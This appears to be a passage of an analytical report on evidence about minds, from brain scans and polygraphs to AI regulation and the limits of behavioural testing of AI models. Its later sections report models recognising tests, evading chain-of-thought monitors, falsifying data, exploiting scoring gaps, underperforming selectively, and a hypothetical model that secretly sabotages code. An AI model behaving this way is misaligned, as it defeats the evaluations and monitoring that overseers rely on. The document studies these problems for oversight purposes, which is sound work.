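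Jones and colleagues say that the classifier's 71 per cent beats ordinary people, who do only slightly better than a coin flip. The comparison is unfair because the people in the experiments that Kuersten and Medaglia review were choosing between five categories, while the classifier had only two. But the legal conclusion that Jones and colleagues draw is modest. Some legal scholars suspect that "knowing" is just a label that judges and juries give to people they want to punish more. A difference in brain activity, even one that shows up only in some conditions, is some evidence that the legal distinction is real.

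Vilares and colleagues do not propose scanning defendants, and they call it "absurd" to suggest that classifying brain data could replace the assessment of a defendant's state of mind. The scanner has to be running when the person acts, which it almost never will be during a crime. They add that the same brain activity might occur in situations that have nothing to do with knowledge or recklessness. Their participants all came from one part of Virginia and faced no risk of jail. Jones and colleagues likewise say that the experiment has implications for criminal justice policy but not for the evaluation of individual defendants.

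Kuersten and Medaglia doubt that the experiment captured knowledge and recklessness. The researchers analysed scans from the moment when participants saw the suitcases, whereas the Code is concerned with what people think when they act. They also did not ask participants how likely they thought they were to have the contraband. The classifier worked only when the picture of the guards came first, but the order of the two pictures should not change whether someone knows what is in the only suitcase on the screen. Kuersten and Medaglia suspect that the classifier had detected some part of the decision-making process.

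They are less convincing when they suggest that participants misjudged the trials with one suitcase. They rely partly on studies in which people misclassified other people's mental states, which are poor evidence that participants could not work out that the only suitcase must be the full one. The classifier's trouble with the 50 per cent risk might just mean that the scanner was too crude.

They argue more broadly that behavioural methods suit the question better, because the Code defines its categories in ordinary psychological terms, and people's words and actions are the basic evidence for those states of mind. A scan that agrees with this evidence adds little, and we should doubt one that contradicts it. So researchers should first find reliable ways to produce and measure a state of mind, then show that it matches the Code's definition, and only then look for it in the brain. Vilares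 and colleagues partly concede the point. They could label the training scans only by relying on the common-sense inference that a person who chose the single suitcase knew what was in it.

However, this argument is about the order of research and doesn't permanently rule out brain evidence. Kuersten and Medaglia accept that once researchers had securely linked a pattern of brain activity to a state of mind, the pattern might be used in place of behavioural evidence. It would be most useful when behaviour is missing or misleading, but it would also be hardest to check in those cases.

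### The polygraph and the problem of base rates

Government agencies used polygraphs to try to screen minds before brain scanners existed. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily processes while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the chart whether the person is lying. Police use it to investigate particular crimes, and agencies also use it to screen employees and job applicants when there is no particular crime to investigate.

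The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence, mainly to judge whether the polygraph could screen staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories. It found 57 studies good enough to use, all about specific incidents and most using mock crimes. In such cases the polygraph could tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". Its accuracy is limited because the responses it measures are not unique to lying. An honest person who is afraid of not being believed may react just as a liar would.

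The committee measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The National Research Council reports a median of 0.86 in the laboratory studies, and the committee thought that real examinations were less accurate. On the same measure, the brain-scan classifier scored 0.79 when it distinguished certainty from a 20 per cent risk.

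Whether an index of 0.86 is good enough to catch spies depends on the base rate, which is how common a property is in the group tested. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and generously assumed an accuracy index of 0.90. The examiner also has to choose a threshold, which is how suspicious a chart must look for the person to fail. The table gives the committee's figures for two thresholds and the probabilities that follow from them.

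| | Threshold that catches most spies | Threshold that spares most innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | about 1 in 4,200 | about 1 in 1,250 |

If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of spies who fail and *f* the share of innocent people who fail, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With the stricter threshold, *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, which gives about 0.005. If half the employees were spies, the same test with the same threshold would give 0.83, because far more of those tested would be spies and fewer would be innocent.

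A pass can mislead too. Before the test, each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. With the lenient threshold, passing lowers that chance only to about 1 in 1,250. An official who concludes that an employee is loyal because she passed is relying almost entirely on the rarity of spies.

Real spies might pass the test more often than this example suggests, since the calculation assumes that none of them tries to beat it. IT World Canada reported that even silently counting backwards can alter a person's responses. The committee worried that serious spies would have the most reason to learn such tricks.

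The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening their staff. If they used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to further investigation and never directly to dismissal. Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test to follow up with, and no such test exists for spies. The council accepted that polygraph screening might deter some spies and prompt some confessions, but it found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with a dummy machine they believe is real. It was more worried that officials would trust a passed test and relax their other precautions.

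American courts have mostly kept polygraph results away from juries. In Frye (1923), an appeals court in Washington excluded an early lie test based on blood pressure because it had not gained general acceptance among scientists. In Scheffer (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, citing the lack of consensus that polygraphs are reliable. Four of the justices also argued that judging who is lying is the jury's job. Most states also exclude the results, though some courts admit them if both sides agreed to the test beforehand.

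In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that an estimated 400,000 workers a year had been suffering adverse consequences after wrongly failing a test. But Congress exempted government agencies, and at the time of the article the FBI and the Secret Service still used polygraphs in hiring, while 62 per cent of police departments required applicants to take one. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the department later cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. The exemption had little to do with accuracy, since the committee found the weakest evidence for using polygraphs to screen for spies.

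Some objections to lie detectors, such as the four justices' point about the jury, would apply even to a perfect one, and Vilares and colleagues make a similar point about brain scans. But the main reason for rejecting or restricting the polygraph was that nobody had validated it for the proposed use. Validating a test means comparing its results with cases in which researchers know the truth by other means. They can do this with a mock crime, because they know who committed it. It is much harder with spies, because some spies may pass and never be caught. The committee also found that the agencies were not collecting their screening results in a form that would let anyone check the test's accuracy. Even good evidence that a polygraph can identify which of several suspects took a file would not show that it can find a spy among 10,000 employees when nobody knows whether there is one.

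## What do AI laws and proposals require developers to show?

No AI law in force in the European Union or California requires an audit of a model's internals. Developers must test how their models behave and record the results, and some must publish a summary. However, the European Commission, which enforces EU law on the most capable models, has had explicit authority since the summer of 2026 to demand a model's weights when it investigates one.

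| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must provide | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Evaluations of the most powerful general-purpose models, including adversarial tests | Mainly behavioural |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | A technical file on each high-risk system | Documents, including test reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 92, with Regulation 2026/1755 | In force | Access to a model, if the Commission asks for it | Any kind, including internals |
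| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Evaluations, and access for outside evaluators | Mainly behavioural, with some access to internals |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports | Documents |

### Tests and documents under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and for the products, or "systems", that companies build on them. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and must carry out and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists risk mitigation and incident reporting among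 their other duties.

Adversarial testing is behavioural. "Evaluation" is a broader term that could include the results of a probe, but Article 55 doesn't require them. If inspecting internals became normal good practice, a regulator could argue that the article's existing reference to the state of the art covered it.

Annex IV applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the developer's technical file to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The file must also explain the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise for, and include signed and dated test reports.

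All of this is documentary evidence, and "general logic" is ambiguous for a trained model. Suppose the makers of A, the honest coding model, and B, the sabotaging one, built them into high-risk products. They could describe how many layers each model has, what data they trained it on and what they rewarded, and the two descriptions might be identical. To explain how B decides what code to write, they would need interpretability, which Annex IV does not mention. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can correctly interpret its output, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that it sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. A picture highlighting the words that most influenced an answer might be enough to comply.

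Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested what might happen if companies did use interpretability to describe a system's logic. It examined circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model that supposedly produce a particular behaviour. The model was GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". An analyst looking for the circuit has to make several choices, such as how to disable a connection and how to measure the effect. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of choices, all taken from published methods, and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement that a company might file under Annex IV.

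About half the combinations produced a statement. Two statements picked at random disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the second most common in the late layers. When Mahale fixed the most influential choice, the measure of effect, the rate of disagreement fell only to 59.4 per cent. The rate was still 27.1 per cent among circuits of the same size with statements that named only early, middle or late layers.

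Circuits of a given size agreed with each other more than random ones did, so the software was finding something real. Mahale counted every combination of settings equally, whereas real analysts would tend to choose the same popular ones and so might disagree less often. The study also covered only one small model doing one task. But if the law required an account of a model's circuits without fixing the method, a company could try many settings and file the account it liked best.

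Nobody has to file under Annex IV yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Omnibus left Annex IV and Article 55 unchanged. It also kept a provision in Annex VII of the Act for systems that need a certificate from an independent body. That body may examine the trained model and its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means of checking have failed.

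### What the code of practice says about internals

The Act gives developers of general-purpose models little practical detail, so the Commission published a code of practice in July 2025. Companies may follow the code or show compliance in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains in *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). However, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

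A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to carry out a full risk assessment before it releases a model. The listed methods include reviewing the training data for signs of tampering, which might reveal how B got its objective.

The code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is comparably safe to one already assessed or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must get "adequate access", for example to activations, gradients, the raw scores behind the model's choice of each token, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises these terms in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

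This is the clearest reference to internals in the EU's rules for developers, but it concerns access. Evaluators don't have to base any conclusion on what they find inside, and could use the gradients only to write harder tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires signatories to use methods that minimise deception by the model during an evaluation. But the examples given are ways to get more out of a model in a test, such as better prompts, extra tools, more computing time and further training, so the code's main response to a deceptive model is stronger behavioural testing.

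### The Commission's power to look inside

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can also evaluate a model itself. *Article 92* of the Act allows it to do so to check a company's compliance when the company's documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the separate power to demand information as the foundation of enforcement, so in an ordinary compliance case officials would read the documents before asking for the model.

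Article 92 mentions access through an API (an interface for sending queries to a model) and through other technical means, "including source code". Source code contains instructions for running a language model. The article does not mention the model's weights, which hold anything it learned in training.

The European Commission removed the doubt in July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials may now request the weights and access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", which seems broad enough to cover reading and patching activations. They can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what they did, which would make it harder for the developer to learn how to pass the next inspection.

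An official who suspected B of sabotage could therefore obtain white-box access today if the request was appropriate to the aim of the evaluation. But the official isn't required to request it, and the regulation doesn't prescribe a method for inspecting a model or define what result counts as a failure.

The Act also does not make it an offence for a model to have a hidden objective. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for things it does or fails to do, such as refusing access. If inspectors found B's objective, the Commission would still have to show that the company had broken a duty, perhaps by failing to assess or reduce a systemic risk. Like criminal law, the Act allows punishment only for conduct, in this case the company's rather than the model's.

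The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office a new power over companies that build products on their own general-purpose models. The office can generally order these companies to give access to the products and explain them.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played. The law does not require developers to use outside evaluators, and it does not require anyone to examine a model's internals.

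Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if the developer provokes it in a test designed to do so. This rule applies only after a model has deceived its developer, so the makers of B would have nothing to report under it until B acted.

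SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's independent audits but kept civil penalties, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Seth and Sankarapu write that legislators kept the earlier bill's concern with catastrophic risk, but they mistakenly list civil penalties among the provisions dropped.

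### Do laws presume evidence that auditors cannot get?

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu published an inventory of 21 AI governance instruments. Seventeen are laws, codes and guidelines that 13 jurisdictions have introduced since 2019, and they included the other four, among them SB 1047, for comparison. For each instrument, they estimated how much access to a model checking developers' claims under it would require. They compared this with the access that outside evaluators could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, and they call the difference the "audit gap".

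They found that every instrument had a gap for at least one of the claims it covers. In most cases, they thought better access arrangements could close the gap. They were more pessimistic about SB 53 and the EU's high-risk rules, which they thought rest on evidence that independent evaluators cannot yet produce. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit did best. It mostly covers properties that a behavioural test can measure, such as whether a system treats groups differently or copes with unusual inputs.

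Seth and Sankarapu's inventory depends heavily on what they think a law implies. SB 53 does not require a developer to prove that a model has no hidden objective. They argue that a report on catastrophic risk means little unless the developer can rule one out, but accept that a company can comply with the law without doing so. It is more accurate to say that SB 53 lets companies make safety claims that nobody else can check than that it demands impossible proof.

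Some of the paper's classifications are also open to question. Only four of the 21 entries were checked against the original legal texts. The paper classes the EU code of practice as relying on behavioural access, although the code names activations and gradients. The paper was also written before the Commission's July regulation, which gives one regulator legal access to much more than the voluntary evaluators had. Even with that access, an official who had B's weights would still need a reliable way to find the objective in them.

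### A pilot for evidence from internals

To find out whether outsiders can check such evidence, Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in six steps.

1. The developer makes a claim that a verifier can check against examples the developer has not seen. It might claim that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon.
2. The developer supplies three lines of evidence in addition to its ordinary test results. A probe should be able to tell from the activations whether a prompt is asking for such help. Activation patching should identify parts of the model that it needs in order to refuse. A comparison of the model before and after safety training should show that the mechanism appeared during that training.
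3. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum thresholds in advance. The probe must score at least 0.95 on the accuracy index that the polygraph committee used, where 0.5 is chance. Disabling the parts found by patching must shift the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the comparison must show an increase after training. The developer and verifier may agree on stricter thresholds but not on looser ones.
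4. The verifier repeats the analysis inside a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that can run the model while keeping its weights sealed.
5. Both sides keep to a fixed limit on computing, such as one day's use of a single H100 chip. This prevents the verifier from searching until something suspicious turns up.
6. The verifier publishes the result whether it reproduced all of the evidence, some of it or none.

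The pilot calls for three lines of evidence because any one of them could mislead. A probe might recognise requests about weapons by their vocabulary, using information that doesn't affect whether the model refuses. Patching would help expose this, because disabling the parts of the model that carry that information would leave the refusals unchanged. A developer might also train a model to produce a tidy pattern for the probe to find. Seth and Sankarapu admit that their design makes this harder but does not rule it out.

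The first step limits what the pilot could show. The verifier needs examples with known answers. These are easy to get for refusals, because anyone can see whether a model refused, but much harder to get for the claim that a model has no hidden objective. The makers of B might claim that it writes secure code for real customers, but the verifier could test this only with examples that B mistook for real work. The pilot could show that evidence from internals is reproducible, which would be useful after Mahale's results, but its main example is a claim that behavioural tests can already check fairly well.

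The 0.95 threshold has a similar problem. It comes from an experiment in which probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 at distinguishing honest from deceptive answers. Recognising dangerous requests is a different task, and probes might perform much better or much worse on it.

Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think verifiers could already run probes and limited patching in an enclave on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but they call full patching on models with more than 405 billion weights "aspirational". Comparing a model before and after training is also unlikely to happen soon, because developers may not want to hand over the earlier version. So at first, verifiers probably couldn't run the full procedure on many of the powerful models that Article 55 covers. Seth and Sankarapu's goal for 2028 is that companies can attach a certificate from a 72-hour audit to their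 Article 55 documents.

### Who wants governments to require inspection?

Seth and Sankarapu would add the pilot to the voluntary agreements under which evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, an American nonprofit, already test models before release. They do not want governments to make it compulsory. If the pilot failed, they would want governments to ask developers to support narrower safety claims.

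Amodei's 2025 objection to requiring inspection was partly about timing, and his 2026 proposal did not reverse it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites his essay's estimate that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years. It also cites the essay's milder proposal to make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. Such a rule would show regulators which companies inspect their models' internals, but a company that did not inspect them could comply by saying so.

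The Federation, an American policy organisation, published the memo to persuade the US government to speed up interpretability research. It recommends making this research a priority in the national research plan and funding it with grants, prizes and tax credits. It also suggests agreements for companies and interpretability researchers to work with federal agencies to find and fix weaknesses in AI systems used for national security.

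The memo's third recommendation is that federal agencies buying AI for high-stakes work should favour systems whose workings people understand better, for example by counting a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. This would give companies that want government contracts a reason to make their models easier to inspect, even without a law requiring it. But agencies would need a way to rank systems by how well people understand them, and the Federation of American Scientists concedes that it may be too early to develop one.

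SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, comes closest among the proposals in the inventory to mandating audits of model internals. It is the only entry classed as needing white-box access. But the bill's independent audits were meant to establish whether a developer had met its legal duties, and an auditor could have completed one without examining any of the model's activations.

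## What can behavioural tests prove, and what can they not?

Behavioural tests are most conclusive about what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, which showed that it had this ability without anyone needing to understand its internals.

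The tester has to check how the model succeeded, because it may have used a different skill from the one the test was meant to measure. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the model sometimes recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted the test's answers.

Failing a test proves less about a model's abilities than passing one. The institute stressed that its results show the minimum a model can do, not the maximum. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. The model scored 99.9 per cent inside special software that rival developers could not use, and 62.7 per cent inside the standard software. A regulator who saw only the lower score would have underestimated the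 model, even though it had not concealed any ability.

Tests can also measure how often a model goes wrong on a defined task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report published with the model, describes simulated offices where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, leaked data, made unauthorised purchases or did something else unwanted in 18.8 per cent of cases, compared with 3.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI added instructions about when to ask for the user's approval, the older model's rate fell by more than half, to 8.0 per cent, and the newer model's fell to 3.0 per cent.

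Outsiders can compare rival companies' models in the same way. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan tested how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Testers can also check for bias this way, by submitting thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the model's ratings, without investigating why it prefers some names.

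But a precise score can measure the wrong thing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports advice from Anthropic, which points out that a model refusing every question about suicide would do well on a test that counted refusals but would fail a person in crisis.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each use. As with Srivastava's hidden trigger, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*, which gives about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 3/*n*. So after *n* clean trials, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Bounding the rate at 1 in 100 takes about 300 clean trials, and bounding it at 1 in 100,000 takes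 about 300,000.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra and had an automated monitor grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor never gave the top grade, which was for acts that formed part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/*n* rule, we can be 95% confident that the rate of such flags on similar tasks is below about 1 in 18,000. This is a strong result for one round of testing, but it is still consistent with up to 55 of these flags a day for a model that does a million such tasks daily.

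The bound applies only to detected failures. If the monitor misses half of all failures, the bound on the true rate doubles to 6/*n*. This is a practical concern because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to.

The trials also have to cover varied tasks and prompts. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and the model falsified nothing. This puts the rate below about 1 in 6,700 for that task with that explanation, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would falsify data in other work.

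### Two assumptions behind the bound

Anyone who applies the 3/*n* rule to a released model assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does after release.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can currently know whether trials of an AI model resemble real use. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30, because physics relates speed to force. Regulators have no comparable theory for language models. In one example, a regulator tests whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests from children. Every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help", and no safe one does. The toy could pass by refusing any request with that word, and then explain how to build a bomb to a child who asked without using it.

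If the trials are a random sample of real use, the 3/*n* rule works without a theory of why a model behaves as it does, just as a pollster with a random sample of voters needs no theory of why people vote as they do. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that no test of this kind, however large, can show how a model will behave in future. But a regulator testing a model before release has no real use to sample from, and customers may later use the model in ways nobody tried.

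Small differences in a test's wording can greatly change its result. The AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether internet use was allowed, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A tester who tried only one version would have reported a rate of 12 per cent or 0.4 per cent, depending on the version, and real customers will write both kinds of instructions. Long conversations cause a similar problem, because a model that handles a harmful request well in the first message may give way by the fifth.

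A model can behave differently when tested even if the tasks are perfectly realistic. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that had a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line barely affected Claude Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it tentative. If the result holds, a tester who announced the test would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating on that task by a factor of about five.

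### The argument against absence claims

A hidden objective would violate the same assumption on purpose. The argument that tests cannot rule one out has three premises:

1. The record of a behavioural test contains only what the model wrote and did during the test.
2. A model with a hidden objective could write and do the same things during the test as a model without one.
3. If both models would produce the same record, the record is no evidence about which of them the tester has.
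4. Therefore a clean record cannot show that a model has no hidden objective.

The premise about the record is true by definition, but the record can contain more than answers. Many models write working notes, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and a tester who can read these notes may find a plan in them. B, the model that sabotages its customers' code, would also have to keep its plan out of these notes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information, so this source of evidence may be getting weaker.

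Santos-Grueiro formalised the premise about evidence, and it is hard to dispute. The argument therefore depends on whether a model can conceal an objective, and whether it can do so in every test.

Some concealment is clearly possible. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites work by van der Weij and colleagues showing that people can prompt or train language models to underperform selectively on tests of dangerous abilities. Santos-Grueiro's small model complied only when there were signs of an evaluation. In both cases, researchers set out to produce the behaviour. Fable 5.2, which cheated less when told about a benchmark, is closer to a natural case, but its behaviour is very different from protecting a secret goal.

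Consistent concealment is much harder. If B gave itself away in one test in 1,000, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 5,000 independent tests undetected. Fable 5.2 still took the shortcut 7 per cent of the time after being told about the benchmark, a rate that would expose it almost at once.

A clean test record can be good evidence that a model has no hidden objective if models that have one often reveal it. Suppose that one model in 100 has a hidden objective, that harmless models always pass, and that models with a hidden objective pass one time in ten. A pass then lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. If models with a hidden objective always pass, the chance stays at 1 in 100. But testers who have never caught a model revealing a hidden objective cannot measure how often it does, so they can't tell which calculation applies.

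How seriously to take this argument depends on how well models can recognise tests. One could object that the argument would undermine the testing of any product, since even a toaster might, in principle, be safe only while someone is testing it. Nobody takes this possibility seriously for a toaster, because it cannot recognise a test. But some carmakers did programme their cars to recognise emissions tests, and a language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

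### Can models tell when they are being tested?

In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use by showing them transcripts of both and asking which were which. Konrad and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans 0.92 on the accuracy index the polygraph committee used, where 0.5 is chance.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and found that the leading ones did well above chance, while four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. But the answers could depend heavily on the question. GPT-5.4 put the chance that some transcripts came from a test at 5 per cent or less when asked about the motivation behind them, but above 89 per cent when asked about their origin. The scores also show only whether a model can identify a test when asked, and a model that can do so may never consider the question while working.

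System cards give some idea of the habit. The table draws on OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, on Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, and on *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which critiques Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Model | Tests | Share of cases with awareness | What counted as awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Anthropic's alignment tests | About 13% | The model called out the test or refused to answer |
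| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | 9.6% | The chain of thought showed awareness of a test |
| GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort | Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | 50.6% | The chain of thought showed awareness of a test |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Anthropic's automated audits | 43% | Readings of the model's internals linked a belief that it was in a test to a choice it made |

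The rows use different tests and definitions, so they don't show a trend by themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 2.8 per cent on the replayed coding tasks, while the rates for three earlier Claude models in Anthropic's audits were between 32 and 36 per cent. Comparisons within a single method do suggest an increase. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

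If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, only the trials in which it suspects nothing count towards *n*. Suspicion in half the trials would double the bound from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. A tester could make up for that by running twice as many trials if the model always stated its suspicions. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and then the tester may not know which trials to count. Apollo Research, which had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

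Awareness of being tested also matters only if it changes what a model does. The best evidence that it does comes from experiments that remove it. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in Sonnet 4.5's activations that they associated with fake or suspicious situations. Transformer reports that the model then mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test simply made the model's ethical principles more salient. In FAR.AI's discussion *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that covert misbehaviour also increased after researchers removed reasoning about being tested.

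cheema complains that Anthropic reported how often awareness affected Mythos 5.2's choices but gave little indication of whether it made them better or worse. It could do either. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its hacking challenges were simulated and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it knew they were fake, the test exaggerated the danger. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds. A model that mistakes a real environment for a test could do damage while believing its actions were harmless.

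### Realism, monitoring and further training

Testers can try to make their tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic did this with Petri, a tool that uses one model to test another in invented scenarios. Its researchers added a classifier that checks for realism and rewrote implausible scenarios by hand. In trials on 10 models, both changes reduced the models' awareness that they were being tested.

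OpenAI went further by replaying real tasks. Its researchers kept each past conversation up to the final turn, had the new model produce that turn, and used another model to simulate the responses of any software it called. Shown the original and simulated versions side by side, GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable. Yet GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of its runs, against 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. Part of the gap may reflect the mix of models that produced the original traffic, but GPT-6 Astra may also detect clues that GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

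This approach might well catch B. Replayed customer work would contain the kind of files that B looks for, and the tester could set the date to any day after release. But a company can replay only situations that have already occurred. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many tests that gave models internet access. Cutting off access protects outsiders, but it may also make it easier for a model to recognise the test.

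Monitoring a model after release avoids the problem of resemblance, because the trials are real use. It also provides many more trials. At a million tasks a day, a model would complete 300,000 in a little over seven hours. OpenAI now monitors all the work involving software tools that GPT-6 Astra does for outside customers. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has begun, by which time B's customers might already be running the sabotaged code. The monitor would also have to detect the sabotage. OpenAI concedes that subtle misbehaviour can look like an honest mistake when a monitor has access only to a model's actions, and security flaws are a very common honest mistake.

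A model may also behave differently because it knows about the monitor. If B behaved well whenever it thought somebody was watching, constant monitoring might keep it harmless as long as it could not find a gap in the monitoring. But OpenAI found that telling GPT-6 Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could make the model write a much shorter one, which occasionally let it escape detection.

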